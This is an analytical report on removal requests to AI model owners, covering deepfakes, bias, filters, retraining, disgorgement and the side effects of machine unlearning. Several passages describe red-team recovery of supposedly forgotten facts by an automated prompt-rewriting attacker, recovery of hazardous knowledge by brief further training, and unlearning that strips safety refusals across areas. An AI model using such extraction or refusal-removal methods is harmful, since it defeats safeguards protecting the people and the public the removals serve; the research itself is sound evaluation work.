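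This standard seems right for a service the owner controls, since the edits people object to and the edits they want draw on much the same skill. It is harder to apply to open-weight models, because the owner must consider how people might get around the safeguards "without significant technical modification", and a user can remove many filters by deleting a few lines of code.

The ban is also narrower than the complaints about Grok. For adults, it covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It leaves out partly nude pictures that show neither, so many edits that put a woman in a bikini would probably be lawful under it. The woman still has a good moral claim against them, because someone has sexualized her in public without asking her, and a model's owner loses nothing of value by refusing such edits.

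Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year, and none of X's three reports assessed Grok. The European Commission and British and Irish regulators are investigating. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, still had its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) open in October. The investigation now focuses on X's duties to protect users from illegal content, and a breach could cost X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that the company deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users.

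A request to stop a model from undressing real people in images passes the five questions. The reason for it is serious, the people depicted have standing to make it, and a tester can check whether the model complies. The owner should change the behavior for everyone rather than wait for each victim to ask. The owner should also leave explicit images out of the training data of any model it intends to publish.

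### Faces and voices

Most imitations of real people aren't sexual. Someone may use a politician's voice in a satirical song, an actor's face in an advertisement, or a daughter's voice in a phone call asking her father for money. A model produces these imitations in similar ways, but their effects on the person imitated vary widely.

Finding every image of a person in a dataset is difficult. Bogen and colleagues ask what a dataset's owner should delete if someone wants all pictures of herself removed. The owner could delete only portraits, or also family photographs, or even street scenes in which she appears in the background. To find them, the owner would need face recognition, which makes mistakes and means processing even more of her personal data. Even after the deletion, a user could upload one photograph of her and put her in a video. Voices raise the same problem, since some models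 can imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio.

A model may also resemble someone without having learned from them. In May 2024 OpenAI paused a ChatGPT voice called Sky because many listeners thought it sounded like the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to lend the company her voice. OpenAI said it had recorded a different actor speaking naturally. If so, there was no recording of Johansson to remove, and the other actor had an interest in selling her own voice. Johansson's best argument would concern how a company presents a voice to the public, for example by encouraging people to think of her.

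The law on likeness mostly regulates uses too. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices against unauthorized imitation and allows claims against suppliers of tools made mainly for that purpose. In the EU, deepfakes have had to carry a label since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A label is often enough for satire, because it tells the audience that the politician shown never sang the song. It doesn't help an actor whose face is used to advertise a product she dislikes, and scammers won't label their deepfakes.

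Under OpenAI's rules for its video generator Sora, living people had to agree before others could put them in a video, while the families of historical figures had to object, as Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter did. Asking the living first is fair, since nobody can monitor every generator. The case for a default ban is weaker for the dead. King can no longer be embarrassed or lose work, his descendants' claim fades with time, and a history teacher may have a good reason to show him speaking. But his family can fairly object to videos that mock him, and OpenAI could block those while allowing others.

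The five questions again lead to changing the behavior. An owner should require consent for realistic imitations of private people and for advertising, and allow labeled satire and commentary about public figures. It should refuse to remove a public figure's face from the model, because removal would also prevent legitimate pictures. A person's claim over her own face doesn't extend to people who look like her, much as an artist can't claim everything painted in her style.

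### What removing bias could mean

A request to "remove bias" doesn't specify a target, because people use the word to mean different and sometimes incompatible things. Suppose an electrical firm uses a model to decide which applicants to interview. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women have the required experience, since the trade hired few women in the past. The model invites 80% of the experienced applicants and 10% of the inexperienced ones, regardless of sex.

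One definition of fairness, called demographic parity, requires the model to invite the same share of each group. A rival definition, equalized odds, requires that equally qualified people have the same chance in each group. If *p* is the share of a group that has the experience, *t* the chance of an invitation for those who have it, and *f* the chance for those who don't, then:

share invited = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

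This gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52% for the men and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% for the women. The model satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity.

| | Men invited | Women invited | Experienced men invited | Experienced women invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52 | 31 | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| After inviting 21 more women | 52 | 52 | 48 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

In the second row, the firm invites every experienced woman and 15 more women without experience, so the model satisfies parity but fails equalized odds. When *p* differs between the groups, both definitions can hold only if *t* equals *f*, which means that the model selects people with and without experience at the same rate.

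Supporters of equalized odds will object that an experienced man now has a worse chance than an experienced woman. Supporters of parity will reply that women lack experience because employers turned them away, so a model that rewards experience prolongs that discrimination. Both have a point, and the better definition depends on the job. If an inexperienced electrician would be dangerous, the firm should prefer equalized odds. If the firm trains its recruits anyway, experience matters less and parity becomes more attractive. The requester has to say which definition the model violates and by how much.

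Deleting records is usually a bad way to meet either one. The model may have learned its preference from accurate biographies and old staff lists, and deleting those would remove true information about who did which jobs. Removal can even create a bias. When Cretu's team filtered images of children out of the training data, the mothers in the model's images looked older. Aslam and colleagues say that current tests of unlearning are poorly suited to subtle biases spread across a whole model.

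Changing a biased behavior can also go wrong. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after attempts to make them more varied had produced Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Varying the faces is reasonable when a user asks for "a doctor", but inaccurate when the request is for a particular army in 1943.

### What the AI Act asks for, and who can complain

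Marino and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools, to identify risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, and reduce them as far as technically feasible. The Act has no general duty to remove bias from a model. It also sets requirements for the training data of high-risk systems. Marino and colleagues think unlearning cannot make up for a dataset that fails these requirements, although they would like lawmakers or courts to confirm this.

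The 2026 amendments let more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The electrical firm couldn't have calculated the shares of men and women without knowing each person's gender. Correcting a bias may require an owner to hold more personal data, while someone like Keller wants the owner to hold less. The firm can address both concerns by keeping this data apart from the training set, using it only for testing, and deleting it afterwards.

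A rejected applicant has standing to complain about her own case, but a single rejection is weak evidence of bias. Finding a pattern requires many applications, which a union, a regulator or a researcher is more likely to be able to collect. As with a public danger, they can request removal without a personal claim.

However, no one person can choose a definition of fairness for all women. Some female applicants would gain from parity, while others might resent being suspected of getting interviews because of it. The owner should hear from several of them, choose a definition, and publish it with the results. The owner must also consider how people use the model. Bogen and colleagues distinguish a tool's risk scores for defendants from a magistrate's use of them, so a court can treat people unfairly even with a model that passes every test.

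If a requester shows a measurable disparity that harms people, the answers to the five questions support changing the behavior, usually by adding missing data or training the model further. They support removing records only where the records are faulty, such as performance ratings from a manager who marked women down.

### Offensive language and political slant

The owner of a model that insults its users can and should train it to stop. Some people also ask for a model that doesn't know any slurs. Such a model couldn't help a moderator recognize abuse, explain to a teenager why a classmate's word hurt, or discuss *Huckleberry Finn*. Deleting every page that contains a slur would also delete the accounts of people who had been called one. The owner should refuse to remove all knowledge of slurs and instead train the model in when to use such words. Later unlearning can undo some refusal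 training, however.

Political slant is the most disputed target, because people who disagree about politics also disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A conservative may see a left-wing slant in a summary of climate science that a physicist considers accurate. If the owner removed everything either side found slanted, the model would lose much of what voters want to ask about. An owner should refuse such a request from anyone, and be even more suspicious of orders from governments.

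A complaint of political bias is easier to judge when it is narrow, such as that a model treats two parties differently. A tester can send the model pairs of requests that differ only in the party's name, then compare how often it refuses and how good its answers are. If the model writes a lively speech defending one party's tax plan but responds to the same request for the other party with a lecture on balance, anyone may fairly ask the owner to correct that. The test can't settle which tax plan is better, and the model may still point out errors in either party's figures.

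## Choosing between retraining, unlearning and suppression

Once a request has passed the five questions, the model's owner should choose a method based on the complaint. Suppose an owner trained a model on private messages from an online support group for alcoholics without permission. A member who finds out has a good complaint even if the model never repeats a word she wrote. In that case, a filter would not help her, because there is no output to hide. Holmen's complaint, by contrast, was that ChatGPT called him a murderer. Nobody could find a record containing the accusation, so deleting records would not have helped him.

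### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues trace such failures to five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do:

1. Suppressing outputs does not replace removing data. A filter can keep the support group's messages out of replies, but the owner still has them and still benefits from having trained on them.
2. Removing data does not reliably suppress outputs. An owner may delete a singer's lyrics and find that the new model still recites the chorus, because fans quoted it in their reviews.
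3. A model is not the same as its outputs. Testers usually judge unlearning by asking the model questions, but the answers also depend on what the user supplies. If someone pastes an old copy of the sports club's page into the chat, even a perfectly retrained model can read out Keller's number.
4. Outputs are not the same as their uses. A timetable of evening classes helps students, and it also tells a burglar when the teachers are out.
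5. Unlearning can have unintended consequences. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, give the example of a model that may write worse essays after its owner removes information about bioweapons.

In practice, owners mostly use suppression, whatever the complaint. Gray and Smith summarize a July 2025 meeting at which technical experts told data protection regulators that developers relied mainly on filters and were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning. Suppression suits many requesters, since they often care about outputs, but it doesn't suit the member of the support group.

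### What a filter has to remember

A filter must keep a record of its target, which can be awkward for the person requesting removal. Bogen and colleagues recall that Facebook once tried to stop the spread of intimate images by asking users to upload the pictures to a special tool, which meant victims had to give the company the pictures they wanted to keep private.

Sometimes the owner can store a hash of the target, like the fingerprints that helped LAION find illegal images, and delete the original. This works well for a photograph but badly for a phone number, because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers. Someone who stole the list of hashes could hash every possible number within minutes and see which ones matched. Adding a secret key to the hash would stop a thief who didn't have the key, but the owner could still recover the number, so Keller has to trust the owner with hers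 for the filter to hide it.

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as programmers type, has a filter that works on a much larger scale. It compares each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, with the public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. The filter needs a record of this code, but the record reveals nothing new because the code is already public.

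The filter catches copies better than adaptations. In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, complained that Copilot had produced large chunks of his code even with the filter on. Alex Graveley, who created Copilot, replied that the output was similar to Davis's code but different. Both may have been right, because a program that compares text can miss a passage with renamed variables and a few reordered lines, even though a court might still consider it a copy.

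Davis also couldn't turn the filter on for other people. That choice belongs to users and their employers, who often use it because they worry about copying someone by accident. His license let others reuse the code if they credited him and met certain conditions, so hiding the code wasn't quite the right remedy. GitHub later added a feature that shows users the source and license of matching code, which comes closer to addressing his complaint.

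### From a filter to destroying the model

| Remedy | What the owner changes | What the owner can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or hidden instruction | The system around the model | The target appears less often, as long as nobody gets around the measure |
| Refusal training | The model's behavior | The model usually declines |
| Approximate unlearning | The parameters that support the target | A measured reduction, rarely a proof |
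| Retraining one part | The part that learned from the target | The new part never learned from the deleted records |
| Retraining everything | All parameters | The new model never learned from the deleted records |
| Destruction | The model and everything derived from it | The owner no longer profits from the model |

Unlearning can take far less computation than retraining. Hutson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made a seven-billion-parameter model seem to forget the Harry Potter books in about one GPU-hour (one hour of work by one graphics processor). Training that model had taken 184,000 GPU-hours.

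Retraining one part is possible only if the owner built the model from separate submodels, as in the SISA scheme. Achille, Kearns and colleagues, who all worked at least partly for Amazon's cloud business, point out in *AI model disgorgement* (2024) that the owner can also drop the affected submodel. With smaller submodels, each deletion requires less retraining, but the combined model becomes slower and may become less accurate. The owner of an ordinary model can save copies during training and restart from the last one made before the target went in. This saves the most retraining when the data most likely to attract removal requests are used last.

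Removal can also reveal private information about the requester. Hutson and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which someone who compared a model before and after unlearning could often tell whether a particular record had been in the original training data. This would do Keller little harm, but it could expose a member of the support group as an alcoholic.

### Disgorgement

In law, disgorgement usually means making a wrongdoer give up the profits from the wrong. Achille and colleagues use the word for any method that reduces the effects of improperly used data on a model, including approximate unlearning. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded a harsher remedy.

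The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica, which required the deletion of any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from data collected illegally from Facebook users. In January 2021 the FTC gave the photo app Everalbum 90 days to destroy the models it had developed with improperly obtained user data, including its facial recognition models. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model's abilities come from the data it learned from, so a company that deleted only the photos would keep much of what it had gained from them. In 2022 the Department of Justice obtained a similar order against Kurbo, a weight-management app that had collected children's data.

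Taken literally, "in part" would require deleting a model because of one bad photo among a billion. Hutson and colleagues cite the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend, who thinks courts should consider how culpable the company was, how much the tainted data contributed to the model, and whether a milder remedy would work. By these standards the Everalbum order was reasonable, since a face recognition model built on users' photos gets most of its value from those photos. The same order against a general language model would usually be as excessive as destroying one over nine song lyrics.

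The FTC may be losing interest in deletion as a remedy. Law360 reported in 2026 that the FTC's settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas over allegedly deceptive data practices did not require them to delete any data. On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that all options remained on the table but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". That is a sensible test, but a company allowed to keep both the data and the models has little reason to avoid repeating the conduct.

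If a regulator orders a company to destroy a model, the order should also cover models the company derived from it. Otherwise the company could delete the original and continue selling a smaller model trained on the original's answers.

### How much a model gives back after unlearning

An owner that chooses approximate unlearning needs to know whether it worked, and the usual tests can mislead. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on facts about 200 fictional authors, whom it could not have learned about elsewhere. They then used six methods to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.

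The main score, Forget Quality, compares the altered model with one trained without those authors. It is the p-value of a statistical test, so a score near 1 means only that the test found no clear difference between them. A high score is easier to get with few questions, and the smallest test had only 40, about two authors. The two methods that worked through the prompt and left the parameters unchanged scored almost zero when the model had to forget 20 authors. The other four changed the parameters. When the model had to forget two authors, three of these methods scored above 0.91, and RMU, which was developed for hazardous knowledge, scored 0.765.

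The researchers then used a second AI model to try to recover the facts about those two authors from the four altered models, rewriting unsuccessful prompts and trying again. For the three methods with the best scores, 72.8% to 75.3% of responses counted as leaks, compared with 84.3% for RMU and 87.5% without any unlearning.

These rates may overstate how much the models retained. An AI model graded the responses, and one of the researchers checked ten of the grades by hand and found three wrong. In one case, the altered model described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the grader counted the response as a leak.

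Gupta and colleagues also report no recovery rate for a model that never learned about the authors, and such a model would sometimes guess correctly. Their most prominent example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. Other answers are harder to explain as guesses, such as a sentence about his winning the Prix Goncourt that one model repeated word for word.

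The recovery test covered one small model and two authors, so the rates could be quite different for a large commercial model. But three methods with nearly perfect scores on the standard test leaked only somewhat less than a model that had unlearned nothing. Before an owner tells the member of the support group that her messages are gone, it should pay someone to try to recover them, and it should give her the result along with the standard score.

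### The cost of retraining on request

Retraining avoids this uncertainty about the deleted records, but it takes a lot of computation. Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, cite a figure of about 1.7 million GPU-hours for training the 2023 model Llama 2 70B. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours, on faster processors, for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Owners of the leading models in 2026 rarely publish such numbers.

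Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2 and the model's owner has 16,000 GPUs. The owner receives 1,000 valid removal requests a month, and at the end of each month it starts retraining the model without the data those requests cover.

| | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one retraining | $3.4 million | $61.7 million |
| Cost of a year of monthly retraining | $41 million | $740 million |
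| Cost per request | $3,400 | $61,700 |
| Length of one retraining | 4 days | 80 days |
| Longest wait for a requester | 34 days | 110 days |

The GDPR gives a controller one month to act on a request, and up to two more months if requests are complex or numerous. California's privacy law allows 45 days, extendable to 90. The owner of the older model would miss the one-month GDPR deadline by a few days but meet California's 45-day deadline. The owner of the larger model would miss even the extended deadlines. That owner would also need three sets of 16,000 GPUs, because each retraining would still be running when the next two began.

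The table leaves out staff, safety testing and the burden on customers. Achille and colleagues warn that two training runs, even on the same data, can produce models different enough to disrupt software that relies on them. A company that had built a medical records service on the model would have to retest the service every month.

Leaving a target out of the next model avoids most of these drawbacks, but Gray and Smith report a concern that, as a family of models matures, its owner may keep updating one base model instead of training new ones from scratch. The "next model" would then contain the old parameters with some further training. An owner that promises to leave Keller's number out of the next model should therefore also give her a date by which it will stop using any model descended from the one that learned it.

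### Reasonable best efforts

Since every method falls short somewhere, Bogen and colleagues suggest that judges and regulators expect reasonable best efforts instead of perfect results. For example, they might expect an owner to remove specific data from the model and suppress related outputs. If the model still produced something close to the target after that, they would not seek a massive fine, because they would look mainly at whether the owner had taken reasonable steps.

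About half of the paper's authors worked for Google or Microsoft, which would benefit from this standard, but the case for it is strong. Even a retrained model might produce Keller's number, so a regulator that insisted on a guarantee against this would in effect be banning general-purpose models.

The main objection is that the standard rewards owners for building models from which they cannot remove data. Suppose two owners trained on the support group's messages. One built its model in separate parts, so it can remove the messages within a week, while the other can offer only a filter. If the regulator considers only what they did after the request arrived, both have done their best, and the careless owner may have the better model.

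This objection defeats a standard that considers only what the owner does after a request, but a standard can also cover preparation before and during training. A regulator could ask whether the owner recorded where its data came from, saved copies of the model during training, and confined the data most likely to attract requests to a part of the model it could retrain. Hutson and colleagues call such designs "ready-to-forget" and mention one that deletes data for about 0.3% of the cost of full retraining, with a slight loss of accuracy. At that rate, a deletion from Llama 2 70B would cost about $10,000 instead of $3.4 million, although the saving may not carry over to language models of that size.

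Owners will object, with some justification, that splitting a model into parts makes it worse for everyone, including the many users who never request a deletion. The duty should therefore depend on the data. Hardly anyone will ask an owner to remove an encyclopedia article about volcanoes, so the owner can train the main model on material like that and train separate parts on forum posts and personal pages. An owner that still chooses an undivided model should make up for it, for example by retraining sooner or paying compensation.

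### Matching the remedy to the ground

Best efforts are enough for most grounds, though not for illegal images, which an owner may not keep at any price.

| Ground | Remedy now | Lasting remedy | What does not cure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner used data without permission | Delete the data and stop using them for training | Retrain without them by a stated date, or pay if the requester prefers | A filter |
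| The model reveals a private detail | A narrow filter | Leave the detail out of the next model trained from scratch | Deleting records alone, if the system can find the detail on the web |
| The model reproduces a protected work | Block the work | A license, or a model from which testers with full access cannot extract it | A filter alone, where courts treat the parameters as a copy |
| The model invents a falsehood about someone | Block the accusation | Train the model to admit when it has no information | Retraining on the same data |
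| The model helps people cause mass harm | A filter, with access for vetted users | Leave the narrow target out of the next model | A filter on an open-weight model |
| The model behaves harmfully, for instance by undressing strangers | Block the behavior for all users | Further training and regular tests | Deleting the victims' pictures from the training data |
| The training data contain child sexual abuse images | Delete and report them | Retrain or withdraw the model | A filter or approximate unlearning |
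| The owner built the model mainly on data it obtained by deception | Stop offering the model | Destroy it and the models derived from it | Deleting only the data |

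## How removing one thing damages other parts of the model

A remedy that fits the complaint can still harm people who never complained. Suppose the owner uses approximate unlearning to remove Keller's phone number, and the model then starts getting the town hall's number wrong. This is collateral damage, the loss of knowledge or good behavior that the removal was not meant to affect. Filters can cause it too, for example by blocking answers about everyone who shares a name, but the owner can see what a filter blocks. After changing the parameters, the owner has to test the model to find out what else changed.

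### Why the damage spreads

Many facts and skills depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one answer less likely also moves other answers. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work out how far they move in linear regression, a model simple enough to analyze exactly. Such a model represents each example as a list of numbers *x*, multiplies each number by a parameter, and adds up the results. The sum, written ⟨*x*, θ⟩, is its prediction. Running training in reverse on a deleted example *x*₁ shifts the parameters θ by some multiple *k* of *x*₁. The prediction for another example *x*₂ therefore changes by:

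⟨*x*₂, θ + *k*·*x*₁⟩ − ⟨*x*₂, θ⟩ = *k* · ⟨*x*₂, *x*₁⟩

The last term is large when the model represents the two examples similarly, and zero when they have nothing in common. Dolgova and Stich prove that the expected extra squared error grows with the square of this term, apart from a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, the extra error is about 81 times as large for an example with a similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one as for an example with a similarity of 0.1.

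Researchers find the same pattern in language models, which are far more complicated. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), unlearning did the most damage to answers whose internal representations were closest to those of the forget set. *GONE* (2026) reports a 10% gap in the probability of the right answer between the quarter of retained facts most similar to the target and the quarter least similar.

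Items that are close together inside a model may not be ones a person would call related. *PrivUn* (2026) found that removing some people's personal data also affected other people's data, and that the effect did not follow social ties. The owner therefore can't identify everyone affected by the removal of Keller's data just by looking up her relatives and colleagues.

The usual safeguard is to keep training the model on a retain set. In Dolgova and Stich's analysis of a slightly more complex model, this can restore correct predictions on the retained examples but leave errors on new examples that resemble the deleted ones. An owner who tests the model only on the retain set may miss these errors.

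Some loss of ability in areas close to the target is also legitimate. A model trained without any virology papers would be worse at biology, so Dolgova and Stich count as damage only the loss beyond what retraining without the target data would cause. Most studies of language models have no retrained model, so they compare the edited model with the original, which makes the damage look somewhat larger than it is.

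### Neighboring knowledge

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how damage declines with distance from the target. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages. They removed each set from a fresh copy of a model and tested the copy on the removed passages, on other passages about the same subject, and on the remaining subjects. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. They also used a multiple-choice quiz, but only with Llama 3.1 8B after gradient ascent.

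| Material | Perplexity after removal | Quiz score before | Quiz score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed passages | 4.97 times as high | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 times as high | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 times as high | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Removing the 50 target passages lowered the model's quiz scores almost as much on distant subjects as on the passages' own subject. Since the other subjects covered thousands of passages, the model probably lost much more knowledge outside the target than inside it.

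Gradient ascent is a crude method, and Su and colleagues used it without a retain set to offset its effects. Two gentler methods did less damage, but they also caused less forgetting, raising perplexity on the target itself by no more than 65%. On average, the damage still declined with distance in both models and with all three methods.

A model can also fail to give an answer it can give elsewhere when the conversation touches on a removed subject. *RA²* (2026) describes unlearned models that keep their general scores but fail harmless questions asked near the removed subject. For example, a model asked which pigment makes plants green should answer chlorophyll even if the user first mentions a biology safety review. A student who asks about plants in the middle of a conversation about viruses could get a wrong answer that no ordinary test would reveal.

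### A limit on collateral damage

A model's owner could divide the loss on neighboring material by the loss on the target, and refuse to release the model if the ratio is too high. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) provide the numbers for this calculation in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B to remove the hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. They used the virology, college biology and computer security questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, as neighboring material.

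RMU, the method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, lowered accuracy by 48.4% of its original value on the target and by 27.9% on the neighboring subjects:

collateral ratio = 27.9 / 48.4 ≈ 0.58

For every ten points of hazardous knowledge removed, the model lost almost six points of the virology, biology and computer security knowledge that students and defenders need.

| Method | Loss on the target | Loss on neighboring subjects | Collateral ratio |
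|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | 0.58 |
| Adaptive RMU, a later variant | 53.9% | 49.2% | 0.91 |
| Negative preference optimization | 29.4% | 16.4% | 0.56 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | 1.04 |
| Obliviate, another unlearning method | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0 |

These losses understate the damage, because a model that only guesses still gets about a quarter of the questions right. Gradient ascent reduced the model to guessing, so the 55% and 57% losses it caused are close to the maximum.

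RMU seemed much more precise in its original tests, where the MMLU score of a different model fell by only one point. But the MMLU score is an average across 57 subjects. If a model loses 28% of its accuracy in three of them and none in the others, the average falls by only about 1.5%, so an owner who looks only at the average will hardly notice that the model has become bad at teaching biology.

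Obliviate has a perfect ratio because it removed almost nothing, so the owner must also require a minimum loss on the target. The owner should also limit the neighboring loss itself, since even a ratio of 0.2 can mean losing important knowledge if the target was large.

The owner must also choose the measure in advance. Su and colleagues define a similar ratio using the logarithms of the increases in perplexity. In their quiz experiment, this ratio is about 0.78 for the same subject, compared with 0.39 when calculated from quiz scores. An owner who could choose afterwards would be tempted to report the lower number.

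The right limit depends on the reason for removal. For Keller's number, it should be close to zero, because a filter already protects her fairly well and nobody else should get a worse model to improve that protection. For a protocol that could help start a pandemic, an owner might accept a ratio of 0.25, but every method in the table that removed anything exceeded that ratio.

Results from one model don't transfer reliably to another. Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much each method changed the parameters' sensitivity to different texts. By this measure, RMU changed almost nothing in the larger Qwen3 32B, but in Zephyr 7B it affected neighboring texts at least as much as the target. Large changes for general text came with a severe loss of general accuracy. But across the 12 methods, how much more sensitivity changed for the target than for its neighbors was unrelated to how much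 more accuracy the target lost than its neighbors, so the measure can't replace a test of neighboring knowledge.

The removal may not even last. When the researchers briefly trained the RMU version of Llama further, it regained 27 percentage points on the hazardous questions. If an owner published such a model, an attacker could recover much of the removed knowledge, while ordinary users would still have a model that is worse at biology.

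### Safety behavior

A removal can damage more than a model's knowledge. Owners train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some customers want part of that training undone. For example, a medical chatbot has to discuss drug doses that a general assistant might avoid. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an owner can remove refusals in one area without affecting refusals in other areas.

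The researchers collected harmful prompts that a model refused and used negative preference optimization to make those refusals less likely. In one experiment, they targeted a category they called "safety", which they drew from public collections of harmful prompts. The table shows the share of test prompts in each area that Mistral 7B refused. The last column shows the results when the researchers also trained the model on examples of refusals from the other areas.

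| Area | Before | After removing "safety" refusals | With retained refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 16.7% | 26.0% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 96.5% | 94.0% |

Refusals in cybersecurity fell by almost as many points as refusals in the target area. Adding examples fully restored refusals in cybersecurity, but only less than a third of the refusals lost in bias and about half of those lost in privacy.

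The damaged model's MMLU score fell only from 59.1% to 58.0%. The researchers kept only versions that lost less than 3% on a sample of MMLU subjects, and this one passed. This shows that an owner can learn little about a model's behavior from a test of its knowledge.

Removing a narrower target did less harm. When the researchers removed refusals about cybersecurity, Mistral's refusals in the safety category fell from 94% to 64%, but its refusals in most other areas barely changed. In Qwen 2.5 7B, safety refusals fell only from 98% to 91%. Similarity again seems to explain why the damage was more limited. Inside Mistral, cybersecurity prompts mainly resembled safety prompts, while safety prompts resembled those in every other area.

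"Emergent misalignment" is a strong name for this. Earlier researchers coined the term for models that gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. Mushtaq and colleagues measured only refusals. They found that their models answered more harmful prompts, but did not check whether the models had become deceptive or hostile. Some of the lost refusals had been unnecessary, since Mistral also refused fewer harmless prompts, 34.5% instead of 42%.

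Ordinary training on compliant answers caused similar damage, so the danger is not specific to unlearning. The experiment removed refusals rather than facts, so it isn't evidence that deleting a phone number makes a model more willing to help with a burglary, but it is a reason for every owner to check for such side effects.

### Repeated requests

Damage can build up over successive removals, so an owner who receives a thousand requests a month can't judge each one on its own. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, taught a small model about invented authors and then removed four of them in each of five successive requests. They combined the model's results on material it should keep into one utility score. With negative preference optimization and a retain set, utility fell from 0.52 to 0.48 after the first request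 and to 0.18 after the fifth. The fifth request alone lowered utility three times as much as the first.

The losses grow because removal requests resemble one another. Removing the first authors also weakens what the model knows about the later ones, whose biographies have a similar form. The owner then removes the later authors at full strength, even though the model has already partly forgotten them, and changes the model more than necessary. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the second of two related removals changes the parameters more than it would have on its own.

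Removing closely connected targets does more damage. When the researchers removed three *Harry Potter* books one after another from Llama 2 7B, the same method reduced the model's scores on retained and general text to zero. Their own method did much better, but still lowered the score on retained text by about a third and the score on general text by about a quarter.

In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested up to 300 successive removal requests, covering invented personal data, copyrighted text and harmful content. They compared the results with a reference version of Llama 3 8B that had never learned the targets.

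| Method, after 300 requests | General knowledge | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| Negative preference optimization | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| Method of Wuerkaixi and colleagues | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| FIT | 65.6% | 57.0% |

FIT skips material that repeats earlier requests, uses gentler methods on texts to which the model is more sensitive, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for each request. Its scores are impressive, but they again understate the damage to nearby material. A separate score, which compares the model with the reference on retained examples, fell from 0.88 after 60 requests to 0.71 after 300. FIT also lowered the larger Qwen3 14B's math score by about ten points.

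Xu and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately make a model collapse by flooding its owner with removal requests. The owner should therefore collect requests and process them in rounds, as *ICCU* (2026) assumes, and add up the effects of the requests in each round before accepting it.

It may also help to start each round from the original model and remove everything requested so far. Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that removing a set of authors from the original model did less damage than removing the same set after several others had already been removed. But the owner then has to keep a copy of the model that still contains Keller's number, and Keller may reasonably dislike that.

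### Unequal effects on minority groups

Removal may protect some people less than others. In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) studied emails from the energy company Enron, in which the Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times and Allentown's 484 appears once. They made a copy of a random set of emails in which only the area codes differed, each replaced with the rarest one. They trained one model with the original emails and another with the altered ones, then unlearned from each model the emails it had been given.

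Finally, they tried to tell from each model's output whether the emails had been in its training data. Across six unlearning methods, three kinds of attack, three datasets and two models, the versions with rare details leaked at least 20% more in most cases. Models tend to memorize unusual examples more strongly. Standard tests pick the forget set at random, so they rarely include such examples and make removal look safer than it is for the people who are easiest to single out.

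In this study, "minority" means any rare value in the data, so the people affected may include anyone with an Allentown phone number as well as members of small ethnic groups with uncommon names.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) examined models that learn from networks of connected records and found that deleting data about the disadvantaged group reduced accuracy and fairness more than deleting the same share of the advantaged group's data. This makes sense if the model started with fewer examples of the disadvantaged group.

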